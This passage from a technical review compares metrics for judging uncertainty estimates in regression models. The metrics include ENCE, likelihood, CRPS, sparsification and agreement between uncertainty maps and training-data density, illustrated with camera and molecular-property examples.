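The definition that Levi and colleagues put in its place requires the average squared error to match the predicted variance at every level of reported uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\mid\sigma(x)=\sigma\big]=\sigma^2\quad\text{for all }\sigma .$$

In practice, this means sorting the test cases by reported standard deviation and dividing them into $N$ bins of equal size. In each bin, $\text{RMV}(j)$ is the root of the mean predicted variance and $\text{RMSE}(j)$ is the root-mean-square error. The expected normalized calibration error, or ENCE, is the average relative gap:

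$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}(j)-\text{RMSE}(j)|}{\text{RMV}(j)} .$$

The coin-flipping model scores poorly on this metric. Both of its bins have an error of 1, but the reported uncertainties are 0.5 and 2, so the ENCE is 75%.

Levi and colleagues also tested a trained uncertainty output for the four numbers that describe each bounding box on KITTI. The ENCE was initially between 12.6% and 25.4%. Multiplying each output's standard deviations by a constant between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced it to between 4.7% and 8.4%, and quantile recalibration reduced it to between 3.9% and 12.6%. Quantile recalibration can evidently help when the original uncertainties are informative, even though the quantile test can't show whether they are.

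A model that predicts the same standard deviation for every input gets an ENCE of almost zero, the best score, if that value equals its overall error. Levi and colleagues therefore report the ENCE together with a measure of how much the standard deviations vary. The ENCE also bins cases by predicted standard deviation, so a bin can mix inputs close to the training data with inputs far from it.

The ENCE also depends on the number of bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, shows that a calibrated model's ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, because smaller bins give noisier estimates of the error. With 5,000 cases in 36 bins, a calibrated model has an ENCE of about 5%. For Gaussian errors, the expected value with $M$ cases in $N$ bins is roughly $\sqrt{N/(\pi M)}$, so 500 cases in ten bins give about 8%. Comparisons between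 models are fair only if they use the same binning.

### Likelihood and the ranked probability score

Two common metrics score the whole predicted distribution without any bins. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log f_i(y_i)$, where $f_i$ is the predicted density for case $i$. For Gaussian predictions, it is the training loss of a mean-and-variance network plus a constant. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the average over cases of

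$$\text{CRPS}(F_i,y_i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F_i(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y_i]\big)^2\,dz .$$

It has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error if the model predicts a single value. Both are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score.

The table gives expected scores for a model with Gaussian errors whose true standard deviation is 1.

| Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | ENCE | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
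|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 100% | 2.226 | 0.610 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 11% | 1.431 | 0.566 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0% | 1.419 | 0.564 |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 50% | 1.737 | 0.656 |

The likelihood and the CRPS barely change when the standard deviation is 10% too small. Halving the standard deviation worsens the likelihood more than doubling it does, but worsens the CRPS less.

The larger problem is that both scores mix calibration with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model whose errors were 10% larger would have a CRPS of 0.621, worse than the 0.610 of the model whose predicted spread is half its true spread. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) warns that a model can get a reasonable CRPS without being calibrated, by placing probability near the true value. The likelihood is also hard to interpret on its own, because converting the outcomes from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 to it.

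### Sparsification error

Sparsification tests whether the most uncertain predictions are the ones with the largest errors. The tester removes the most uncertain cases step by step and recomputes the average error of the rest, which should fall. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) compares this curve with an oracle curve, which removes the cases with the largest errors, and takes the area between the two as the score. If $S_U(\alpha)$ is the test set without the fraction $\alpha$ of most uncertain cases, and $S_E(\alpha)$ is the set without the same fraction of largest errors, the area is

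$$\text{AUSE}=\int_0^1\frac{\text{MAE}(S_U(\alpha))-\text{MAE}(S_E(\alpha))}{\text{MAE}(S)}\,d\alpha ,$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error and $S$ is the full test set. The score depends only on the ranking, so it can't test calibration.

Zero is also the wrong target for a probabilistic model. An error drawn from a wide distribution can still be small by chance, so even the correct standard deviations don't rank the errors perfectly. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) notes that valid uncertainties correlate only modestly with the errors, at around 0.5. It proposes replacing the oracle with errors simulated from the model's predicted distributions. On a materials dataset, a random forest's uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large on average. Recalibrating them hardly changed the sparsification curve but brought the simulated reference much closer to it.

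### Four metrics and a gap in the training data

In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared four metrics on synthetic data: AUSE, quantile calibration error, negative log-likelihood and Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error. Each of their four datasets had a different source of uncertainty: constant noise, varying noise, two possible outcomes for each input, or a gap in the training data. They scored a trained deep ensemble of five networks, a trained energy-based model (which can represent distributions of any shape) and the true distribution that generated the data.

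In the dataset with a gap, the outcome is a cosine wave plus a little noise. The inputs run from 0 to 1. The training set has no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65, but the test set covers the whole range.

| Predicted distribution | AUSE | Quantile calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.60 | 0.0145 | 36.4 |
| Energy-based model | 1.39 | 0.0298 | 31.2 |
| True distribution | 0.55 | 0.0001 | −1.6 |

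Both models' uncertainty rose somewhat in the gap, so they would have passed a check for a rise alone. By AUSE, the ensemble was almost as good as the true distribution. But the likelihoods are extremely poor, because the uncertainty rose far too little and neither model gave much probability to the true values in the gap. Likelihood and quantile error also rank the two models in opposite order.

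When each input has two possible outcomes, a wrong predicted distribution can get a better AUSE than the true one. The ensemble predicted the average of the two outcomes, with a wide spread around it. Its error was almost always about half the distance between the outcomes, which was also roughly the standard deviation it reported, so its standard deviations ranked its errors almost perfectly. Its AUSE was 0.007, compared with 0.518 for the true distribution.

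A final experiment added increasing noise to stereo camera images and estimated the depth-related shifts between them. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels. Over the same range, the likelihood also got worse, but AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099 and the quantile calibration error improved from 0.266 to 0.169.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues favour the quantile calibration error as the most stable and interpretable of the four metrics, and found that all four become stable on test sets of more than about 1,000 cases. The objection raised by Levi and colleagues applies even to a stable metric, because a random uncertainty can have a very stable score.

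They also advise against rank correlation because it came out close to zero even for the true distribution, but that result is doubtful. In their dataset with varying noise, the noise level is proportional to the absolute value of a cosine, so the rank correlation between the correct standard deviation and the absolute error should be about 0.53. They report 0.03, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

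### A benchmark of calibration metrics

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025, is the broadest comparison. It compared 13 metrics on 16 real datasets of 164 to 34,941 examples each and ten synthetic datasets of 1,000 noise-free examples each. For each dataset, Wibbeke and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of five small networks on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They used ten bins for the metrics that need binning.

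The benchmark also included the interval score and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). The interval score is the width of an interval plus, if the interval misses the outcome, a penalty proportional to the distance of the miss. The CWC is the average interval width relative to the range of outcomes, multiplied by a penalty if coverage is below its target.

Wibbeke and colleagues first ranked the 16 real datasets by each metric and compared the rankings. The metrics fell into two groups, with similar rankings within each group. One group contained the likelihood, CRPS, interval score, pinball loss (a score for predicted quantiles), root-mean-square error and sharpness. The other contained the quantile calibration error, the ENCE and two related metrics that compare nominal and observed frequencies. Some correlations between metrics in different groups were moderately negative, meaning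 that datasets that ranked well by one metric tended to rank badly by the other. On the synthetic data, most of the negative correlations disappeared, but those of the ENCE remained.

The metrics can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Noisy outcomes raise the CRPS and the root-mean-square error even if the model estimates the noise correctly, but the quantile test doesn't penalize noise.

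The conflicts matter more when the model stays the same and only its uncertainties change. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the models for the 16 real datasets and ignored metric changes of less than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

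To find out which metrics were right, they generated perfectly calibrated predictions and then miscalibrated them in known ways. Cutting every standard deviation by 10% raised most of the frequency-based metrics, as it should, but generally changed the scoring rules by no more than the 3% threshold. The threshold explains much of this difference, because a test based on relative change favours any metric whose best value is close to zero. In the Gaussian case above, the same cut raises the CRPS by only 0.3%, while the ENCE rises from near zero to 11%.

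Another alteration multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9. The likelihood reliably got worse, but the other scoring rules often improved. Wibbeke and colleagues count this improvement as a mistake, but it may be right, because the scaling can make predictions more accurate. They had generated each prediction by adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the true value $y$, so multiplying it by 0.9 changes the expected squared error from $\sigma^2$ to $0.81\sigma^2+0.01y^2$, which is lower wherever $|y|$ is less than about $4.4\sigma$.

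The most realistic alteration changed means and standard deviations together, by amounts that varied between cases. Over 100 repetitions, the CWC and the ENCE detected these changes most reliably, and detection was least frequent on the two smallest datasets. Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the metrics need at least 500 to 1,000 samples for consistent results, and they suggest about 100 per bin, which they call an educated guess. They recommend the ENCE for general use, partly because the CWC tests only one coverage level and needs an arbitrary penalty setting. With the setting they used, the CWC also roughly doubles when coverage drops from 95% to just below 95%.

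### Coverage within density bins

Overall coverage can hide a failure in sparse regions, just as it hid the camera's failure at night. For example, 90% of test cases might lie where training data are plentiful and have 92% coverage, while the other 10% lie where data are sparse and have 72% coverage. Overall coverage would still be 90%.

The ENCE can miss the same failure. If the model reports a standard deviation of 1 everywhere and its errors are Gaussian, those coverages imply true standard deviations of about 0.94 in the dense region and 1.52 in the sparse one. The overall root-mean-square error is 1.01, so the ENCE is only about 1%. A density check would detect that this uncertainty map is flat. But if the model raised its standard deviation by 10% in the sparse region, the map would have the right shape even though the intervals there would still be much too narrow.

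Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes calibration at each level of reported uncertainty from calibration at each value of the inputs, and shows that a model can have one without the other. Dividing each error by its reported standard deviation gives a z-score $Z$, and the average of $Z^2$ should be 1. For a set of 13,885 predicted molecular energies, it was 0.96 overall and close to 1 over most of the range of reported uncertainty. When the molecules were sorted by mass, however, the uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main cluster and slightly too small for heavier ones. Calibration seemed rather good where molecules were most common and more problematic at the margins. This is only indirect evidence about training data density, because the molecules compared were from the test set.

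The direct remedy is to estimate the training density at each test input, sort the test cases from sparse to dense, divide them into bins and compute coverage in each bin. Averaging $Z^2$ in each bin also shows how far off the standard deviations are. In the example above, the average would be about 0.88 in the dense region and 2.3 in the sparse one.

Small bins make the results noisy. If the true coverage is $p$, the coverage measured on $n$ independent cases has a standard error of

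$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 50 cases at 90% coverage, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Fifty cases are enough to detect coverage of 72%, but distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 150. With ten bins, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% range by luck. For the average of $Z^2$, Pernot advises at least 100 cases per bin, and up to 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression and its impact on calibration* (2023) sets a minimum of 30 per bin for the ENCE.

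These requirements are hardest to meet in the sparse bins. A random test set of 500 cases has only 50 in its sparsest tenth, so a useful test usually requires collecting extra cases there. Thousands of pixels from one night camera image are not thousands of independent cases, because their errors tend to be correlated.

Density bins still average over different kinds of input. The empty, well-lit tunnel and the unlit road may be equally rare in training and so fall in the same bin. Excellent coverage in tunnels could then hide poor coverage at night. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) makes the general point that binned estimates are not perfectly local. Checking known conditions, such as night and rain, separately helps reveal these differences.

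### Local calibration without bins

Walker, Klaus and colleagues, in *Local Modified Cramér–von Mises Distance for Uncertainty Calibration Assessment in Regression*, propose a measure that needs no bins. It gives a calibration score at any chosen input $m_x$, based mostly on the test cases near it. A Gaussian kernel $K_b$ of width $b$ sets the weight of each case, and another kernel smooths the outcomes. For $N$ test cases, the smoothed observations and predictions are

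$$F_{\text{obs}}=\frac1N\sum_{n}K_{b_x}(x_n,m_x)\,K_{b_y}(y_n,m_y),$$

$$F_{\text{pred}}=\frac1N\sum_{n}K_{b_x}(x_n,m_x)\int f(y\mid x_n)\,K_{b_y}(y,m_y)\,dy .$$

The score is the squared difference between them, added up over all outcome positions $m_y$ and over a range of kernel widths:

$$D(m_x)=\iint w(b_x)\,w(b_y)\int\big(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{obs}}\big)^2\,dm_y\,db_x\,db_y ,$$

where $w$ weights the different widths. If the predicted distributions match the outcomes near $m_x$, the score is small.

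Walker and colleagues tested the measure on Bayesian neural networks trained on data with a hole in it. In the two-dimensional test, they removed the 30% of training points nearest the centre and spread 3,000 test points evenly over an area larger than the training region. Because they had generated the data, they could compute the true distance between the predicted and correct distributions at each point. The rank correlation between that distance and their measure was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.898 to 0.911). The correlation for their earlier method, which uses kernel-weighted neighbourhoods, was 0.900 (0.892 to 0.906), so any improvement is small.

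The user still has to choose how local the measure should be. The correlation fell to 0.734 with a maximum kernel width of 0.5 instead of 0.1, but a width that is too small leaves some points with almost no test cases nearby. The score also drops towards zero at the edge of the test data. Walker and colleagues correct for this with a penalty that grows when the nearby test points lie mostly to one side. The penalty depends only on where the test inputs are, so a high score at an edge does not necessarily mean poor calibration.

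Sparse test data cause a similar problem away from the edges. The formula doesn't divide by the total weight of the nearby cases, so the same mismatch scores only about a quarter as much where test cases are half as dense. The experiments avoided this by spreading the test inputs evenly. An ordinary test set is usually sparse in the same places as the training set, so the measure would understate miscalibration where it matters most for a density check.

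## Measuring how well an uncertainty map matches a density map

If the camera's developers have few measured distances for night images, they can still compare the uncertainty map with a density map. The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the space in which to measure how close two inputs are.
2. Estimate the density of the training inputs in that space.
3. Compute the density and the model's uncertainty, ideally its epistemic part, at the same held-out inputs.
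4. Calculate a score for how well they agree.
5. Compare both with actual errors wherever true values exist.

The agreement score depends heavily on the choices in the first two steps, and only the last step can show whether the uncertainty is the right size.

The inputs in step 3 have to be new to the model. A training input counts as its own neighbour, so the density estimate around it is too high. Near-copies cause the same problem. If the camera records ten frames per second and the developers hold out frames at random, nearly every held-out frame will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. Holding out whole drives avoids this.

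### Choosing the space

The developers could measure closeness by named conditions such as brightness and rainfall, by the depth network's own features, or by features from a separate network. Named conditions are easy to interpret, but a map of brightness and rainfall won't reveal that the training set has no tunnels. Features capture more of the image, but it is hard to know exactly what.

Some researchers compare uncertainty with the density of outcomes instead of inputs. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) predicts the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism, and expects more uncertainty for the high temperatures that are rare in its data. This differs from a test against input density because a rare outcome can come from a common kind of input, and because a model in use has to produce its uncertainty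 before anyone knows the outcome.

Estimating density separately for different kinds of input can also help. *Cluster-based machine learning potentials to describe disordered metal-organic frameworks* (2025), whose models predict the forces on atoms, estimates density separately for each element, comparing hydrogen atoms only with other hydrogen atoms, for example.

### Estimating the density

For $n$ training inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions, the kernel density estimate (one small bump per input, added up) is

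$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width.

A Gaussian mixture describes the data with a much smaller number $M$ of Gaussians, whose weights $w_m$, centres $\mu_m$ and covariances $\Sigma_m$ are chosen to fit the training inputs:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_m,\Sigma_m).$$

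A Gaussian mixture is fast to evaluate, but with $d$ features, each unrestricted covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ parameters to estimate. *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) fits mixtures to 8 or 16 network features, which gives 36 or 136 parameters per covariance matrix. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) uses 128 features, which would require 8,256.

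The simplest alternative is the distance to the nearest training input, or to the $k$-th nearest. If $r_k(x)$ is that distance and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the corresponding density estimate is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d}.$$

These methods can disagree even in one dimension. Suppose ten training inputs lie at 0 and one lies at 3.

| New input | Distance to nearest | Distance to third-nearest | Kernel density, $h=0.5$ | Kernel density, $h=2$ |
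|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.187 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.009 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

The density at 3 is about eight times the density at 1.5 with the narrow kernel, but only about half of it with the wide kernel. The nearest-neighbour distance is the same at 0 and 3, although there are ten training inputs at 0 and only one at 3.

The scale of the features also matters. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and rainfall from 0 to 10 millimetres an hour, a single bandwidth of 5 is narrow for brightness but so wide for rainfall that dry and wet images look alike. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore first rescales every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This gives every feature equal weight, including any unrelated to the outcome. A Gaussian mixture with unrestricted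 covariances can adapt to the scale of each feature, so rescaling should not change its ranking.

All of this is harder in high dimensions. For a smooth density and a large sample, the bandwidth with the lowest mean squared error is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. Ten times as much data therefore allows a bandwidth 37% narrower in one dimension but only 3% narrower in 64 dimensions, so more data adds very little detail there.

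Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, studied kernel estimates when the number of dimensions is large compared with the logarithm of the sample size. Below a critical bandwidth, a few training points make up almost all of the kernel sum. To a first approximation, the log of the estimated density then depends only on the distance to the nearest point, so the kernel estimate adds little to nearest-neighbour distance. For example, with 164 Gaussian points in 51 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the critical bandwidth is about 1.37, and the bandwidth with the lowest mean squared error is below it, at about 0.9.

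### Rank correlation and mutual information

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the test inputs by density with their order by uncertainty. If $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$ and there are no ties, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation between uncertainty and density runs from $-1$ to $1$. A value of $-1$ means perfect agreement, with the highest uncertainty at the lowest density, and a value of $1$ means that uncertainty is lowest where there are the fewest data. Many researchers use the negative logarithm of density instead, which reverses the sign.

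Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For a density score $a$ and a reported uncertainty $b$, it is

$$I(a;b)=\iint p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\,da\,db .$$

The mutual information between uncertainty and density is zero only if the two are independent, and it can detect relationships that rank correlation misses, such as uncertainty that is high at both extremes of density. But mutual information has no sign, so a model with its uncertainty exactly backwards would get the same score as one whose uncertainty correctly rises as density falls. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$, it equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2)$, which is 0.83 for both $r = 0.9$ and $r = -0.9$.

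Both scores also give every test input the same weight, and most test inputs usually come from dense regions. Suppose 5% of inputs are in a sparse region. One model gives all of these inputs higher uncertainty than the rest but otherwise assigns uncertainty at random. The rank correlation between its uncertainty and scarcity is only about 0.14. A second model ranks the dense 95% perfectly but gives the sparse 5% the lowest uncertainties, and its correlation is about 0.72. The second model would be much more dangerous in the sparse region. Plotting the average uncertainty in each density bin reveals the difference.

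### Five regions with a perfect rank match

The following example covers five regions of input space, and the fewer training points a region has, the higher its reported standard deviation. The last column assumes Gaussian errors with a root-mean-square equal to the typical error.

| Region | Training points | Reported standard deviation | Typical error | Error ÷ reported uncertainty | Coverage of 90% intervals |
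|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| B | 200 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.73 | 45% |
| C | 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 93% |
| D | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 99.7% |
| E | 5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.00 | 59% |

The rank correlation between density and uncertainty is $-1$, yet the ratio of error to reported uncertainty ranges from 0.55 to 2.7. Coverage is worst in region B, which has the second-largest number of training points. The outcomes there might be noisy, or the model might be too simple to fit the curve, and neither problem would be visible in the density map. In region D, the model learned well from 20 points, and its intervals are almost twice as wide as they need to be.

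Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number cannot fix this. A factor of 2.73 would correct region B but leave region D's uncertainty five times too large.

Mutual information is even less informative here. If each region counts as one equally likely category, the score is $\log 5\approx1.61$ for all 120 ways of assigning the five standard deviations to the five regions, including the reverse order. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is only 0.6, which does show a problem. But rank correlation doesn't measure size, so the error ratios or the coverage in each region are still needed.

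### Checking density against measured errors

Schultz and colleagues tested how well density predicts errors, using four datasets of material properties, one synthetic dataset and four kinds of model. They held out whole clusters of similar inputs, so that some test cases were far from the training data. Their measure of dissimilarity is

$$D(x)=1-\frac{\hat p(x)}{\max_i\hat p(x_i)},$$

which is 0 at the densest training point and 1 where the estimated density is zero. They chose a kernel that drops to exactly zero at one bandwidth, so every input farther than that from all the training data gets a 1, and the measure can't rank those inputs.

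Schultz and colleagues sorted the test cases into bins by dissimilarity and looked for a cutoff that separated good bins from bad ones. They first counted a bin as good if the model had a smaller root-mean-square error than simply predicting the average outcome. By that definition, a cutoff separated the bins perfectly for 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. It did so for only 9 of the 20 when a good bin was one where the reported uncertainties were better calibrated than a simple baseline. Density was therefore a better guide to the size of the errors than to the quality of the uncertainties. Both results somewhat overstate how well the cutoffs work, because the researchers chose each cutoff to fit the results, and predicting the average is an easy baseline to beat.

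Studies of atomic forces and energies give broadly similar results. *Cluster-based machine learning potentials to describe disordered metal-organic frameworks* reports that force errors tend to be larger where feature density is low, especially for structures outside the training set. But *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a density score does not necessarily scale with the error, so it typically needs recalibration before it can serve as an error estimate.

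The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is seldom close to 1. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), it ranges from about 0.26 to 0.64. Pernot noted that even valid uncertainties give a correlation of only around 0.5.

### A molecular study that used density agreement as a score

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, used agreement with density as a main measure of success. They trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict six chemical properties, including boiling point. The datasets ranged from 2,925 molecules to about two million, and they kept a fifth of each for testing. Each network condensed a molecule into 64 features $z_i$ and predicted the property from a weighted sum of them. The weights were uncertain, with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, so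 the predictive variance was approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 .$$

A molecule therefore gets a low uncertainty if its largest features are paired with the most certain weights. The proposed method, alignment-guided learning, adds a reward for this pattern during training. Choi and colleagues tuned the size of the reward to keep accuracy about the same, and repeated every experiment 30 times. They compared the method with ordinary training on small (1–4%) and large (20–80%) fractions of the available training set.

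They estimated density in the network's 64-dimensional feature space, with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 0.2. The agreement score was the mutual information between the negative logarithm of density and the reported standard deviation. They named the score after Park and Blei's density uncertainty criterion, but it is a much weaker test, because a high score doesn't even guarantee that uncertainty rises as density falls.

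Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no sign, and they judged the direction of the relationship between density and uncertainty from pairs of maps. Each pair shows the same molecules in the same positions, coloured by density in one map and by reported standard deviation in the other. With small amounts of data, the two maps from ordinary training matched little, while alignment-guided learning more often put high uncertainty where density was low. With large amounts, the maps from ordinary training already matched partly, and alignment-guided learning made them match more closely. A rank correlation would have given the direction as a number.

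On the main dataset, which covers how compounds divide between octanol and water, the density score improved substantially while accuracy stayed the same. Calibration error, measured by comparing nominal with observed coverage at a range of confidence levels, barely changed. The density score also improved on the other five datasets, but calibration results were mixed and in some cases slightly worse, so a better match with density evidently doesn't always improve calibration.

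The average reported uncertainty also fell, although the average error did not. If every interval had shrunk by the same proportion, coverage would have fallen at every confidence level. The calibration error could then have stayed the same only if intervals went from too wide to too narrow, which wouldn't show up in the calibration error because it uses absolute gaps. Alternatively, intervals may have shrunk mainly where they had been too wide. Coverage in density bins would help distinguish these explanations.

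The new training method also changes the features, and therefore the density map computed from them. The study thus compares each method's uncertainty map with a different density map, using a bandwidth of 0.2 for both. If the new features are more tightly packed, this bandwidth smooths them more. Some of the improvement could then come from the change in density map rather than from the uncertainty. Using the same density map for both methods, such as one based on a standard chemical description of the molecules, would rule this out.

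It is also hard to know how local the density estimate is. If the 64 features were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, a bandwidth of 0.2 would be far below the critical value that Biroli and Mézard describe, and the estimate would mostly reflect the distance to the nearest molecule. Learned features usually depend on one another and can have any scale, so this may not apply here. Repeating the analysis with several bandwidths would show how much the results depend on that choice.

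Choi and colleagues recommend using density agreement alongside calibration tests, because a model can be accurate where training data are sparse and systematically biased where they are dense. They also note that their random test sets do not include the kinds of shift that occur when chemists explore new molecules.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is an amount per unit of space, so stretching the units unevenly changes it. Suppose the camera's training set has 50 night images taken at light levels between 1 and 10 lux and 900 daytime images taken between 1,000 and 10,000 lux. That is about 5.6 images per lux over the 9 lux night range and 0.1 images per lux over the 9,000 lux daytime range, so the night data is about 56 times as dense as the daytime data.

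On a logarithmic scale, both ranges have the same width because each covers one factor of ten, so the daytime data is 18 times as dense as the nighttime data. The images, the network and its uncertainties are the same in both calculations, but higher uncertainty at night matches this density map and not the other.

The general rule, for an invertible change of coordinates $z=f(x)$ in one dimension, is

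$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Changing coordinates lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how large this effect can be. For instance, replacing every value with its percentile makes the density the same everywhere, so there are no sparse regions.

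They also prove that almost any density ranking is possible. Take any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, the new coordinate

$$z=\int_0^{x}\frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

has density exactly $s(x)$ at the point that used to be $x$. With more dimensions, it is enough to change one of them in this way. Setting $s(x)=1/\sigma(x)$ would then give a perfect match to any continuous uncertainty map whose standard deviations have an upper limit, however poor the map is. This problem has nothing to do with estimation error, because it remains even if the true density is known exactly.

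Nobody is likely to choose such coordinates on purpose, but choosing between lux and its logarithm, or between two layers of a network, can have a similar effect by accident. The remedy is to choose coordinates for a reason. For example, doubling the light has a broadly similar effect on a camera's image at any light level, which favours the logarithmic scale.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest comparing two densities instead of using one. If a change of coordinates halves the training density at some point, it also halves any other density there, so their ratio stays the same. The tester has to choose the second density, and in doing so states what the training data should have covered. For the camera, a sensible choice would be the density of images that cars encounter in use. A low ratio of training density to this second density would then identify conditions that are common on the road but rare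 in training.

### Projections and blind spots

Plotting many dimensions on a flat map can make empty regions look full. For example, if training points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, with none inside, they fill a disc when seen from above. A new input at the centre of the sphere appears in the middle of that disc, surrounded by training points, even though each of them is at distance 1 from it.

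The maps by Choi and colleagues use t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that near neighbours tend to stay together. It adapts to how crowded each neighbourhood is, so dense and sparse clusters can look similar, and crowding on the map is a poor guide to density. Colouring the points by a density estimate from the full feature space, as in this study, is safer, although distances and edges on the map can still be misleading.

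Density in a model's own features also doesn't reflect anything those features leave out, which for the camera's network includes headlight glare. If the network's uncertainty also depends only on those features, neither map will reflect the glare, and the two will match. Related failures are well known in out-of-distribution detection.

The molecular study has this limitation because its density and uncertainty both depend only on the same 64 numbers. Two molecules with identical features get the same density and the same uncertainty, even if their true boiling points are far apart. A second density map, based on another network's features or on named conditions, can catch some of these cases.

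### Methods that calculate uncertainty from density

Some methods pass the density check by construction because they use density to calculate uncertainty. The clearest example is the Gaussian mixtures for atomic models, where the uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. Comparing this uncertainty with the same density estimate always gives a perfect rank match.

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, build density into a regression network. They train a mean-and-variance network, freeze its feature extractor, fit a density model to the features, and then retrain the final layer with the density included. The predictive variance is

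$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,e^{g(z)}},$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $p(z)$ is its estimated density and $g$ is a learned linear function. If $g$ stays the same, a tenfold drop in density makes the variance ten times larger. The learned function can alter the ranking among ordinary inputs, but the variance grows without limit as the density approaches zero. In a toy example, Bui and Liu trained on inputs between $-4$ and $4$, and the intervals widened outside that range, as the formula implies.

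The weather experiment provides more useful evidence because the formula did not guarantee its result. The network forecast hourly temperatures, and its uncertainties were better calibrated and sharper than those of a deep ensemble on both familiar and shifted data.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, do something similar for classification. They first show that standard evidential classifiers, trained perfectly, would report the same amount of evidence for every training input, whether it was common or rare. Their alternative multiplies the number of training examples $n$ by the estimated density $\hat p(x)$, and treats the result as the number of relevant examples. With $K$ classes and a prior worth $\alpha_0$ examples, the uncertainty is

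$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\alpha_0+n\,\hat p(x)} .$$

This uncertainty falls whenever the density rises, so its rank correlation with the method's own density estimate is exactly $-1$, even for a classifier trained on random labels. The uncertainty also depends on the input's units. With two classes, $\alpha_0=2$ and a single input in metres, the uncertainty is 0.02 when $n\,\hat p(x)=98$. Converting the input to centimetres divides the density by 100 and raises the uncertainty to 0.67.

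A density check is more informative when the uncertainty method does not use density. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) compared a density score with the disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers. On a census dataset, disagreement rose sharply as density fell. The ensemble could have failed this test, so the match is evidence about how it behaves, but it does not show whether the disagreement was the right size.

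Methods based on density can be judged only against actual errors, and results differ. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested methods that produce uncertainty in a single pass and found many of them poorly calibrated as conditions gradually changed. It advises against relying only on distance or density in feature space when calibration matters. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for detecting objects in 3D driving scenes. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary recalibration lost most of its benefit, but versions that took feature density into account were consistently better calibrated for the object's type, position and size.

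## Controlled experiments in which the true error is known

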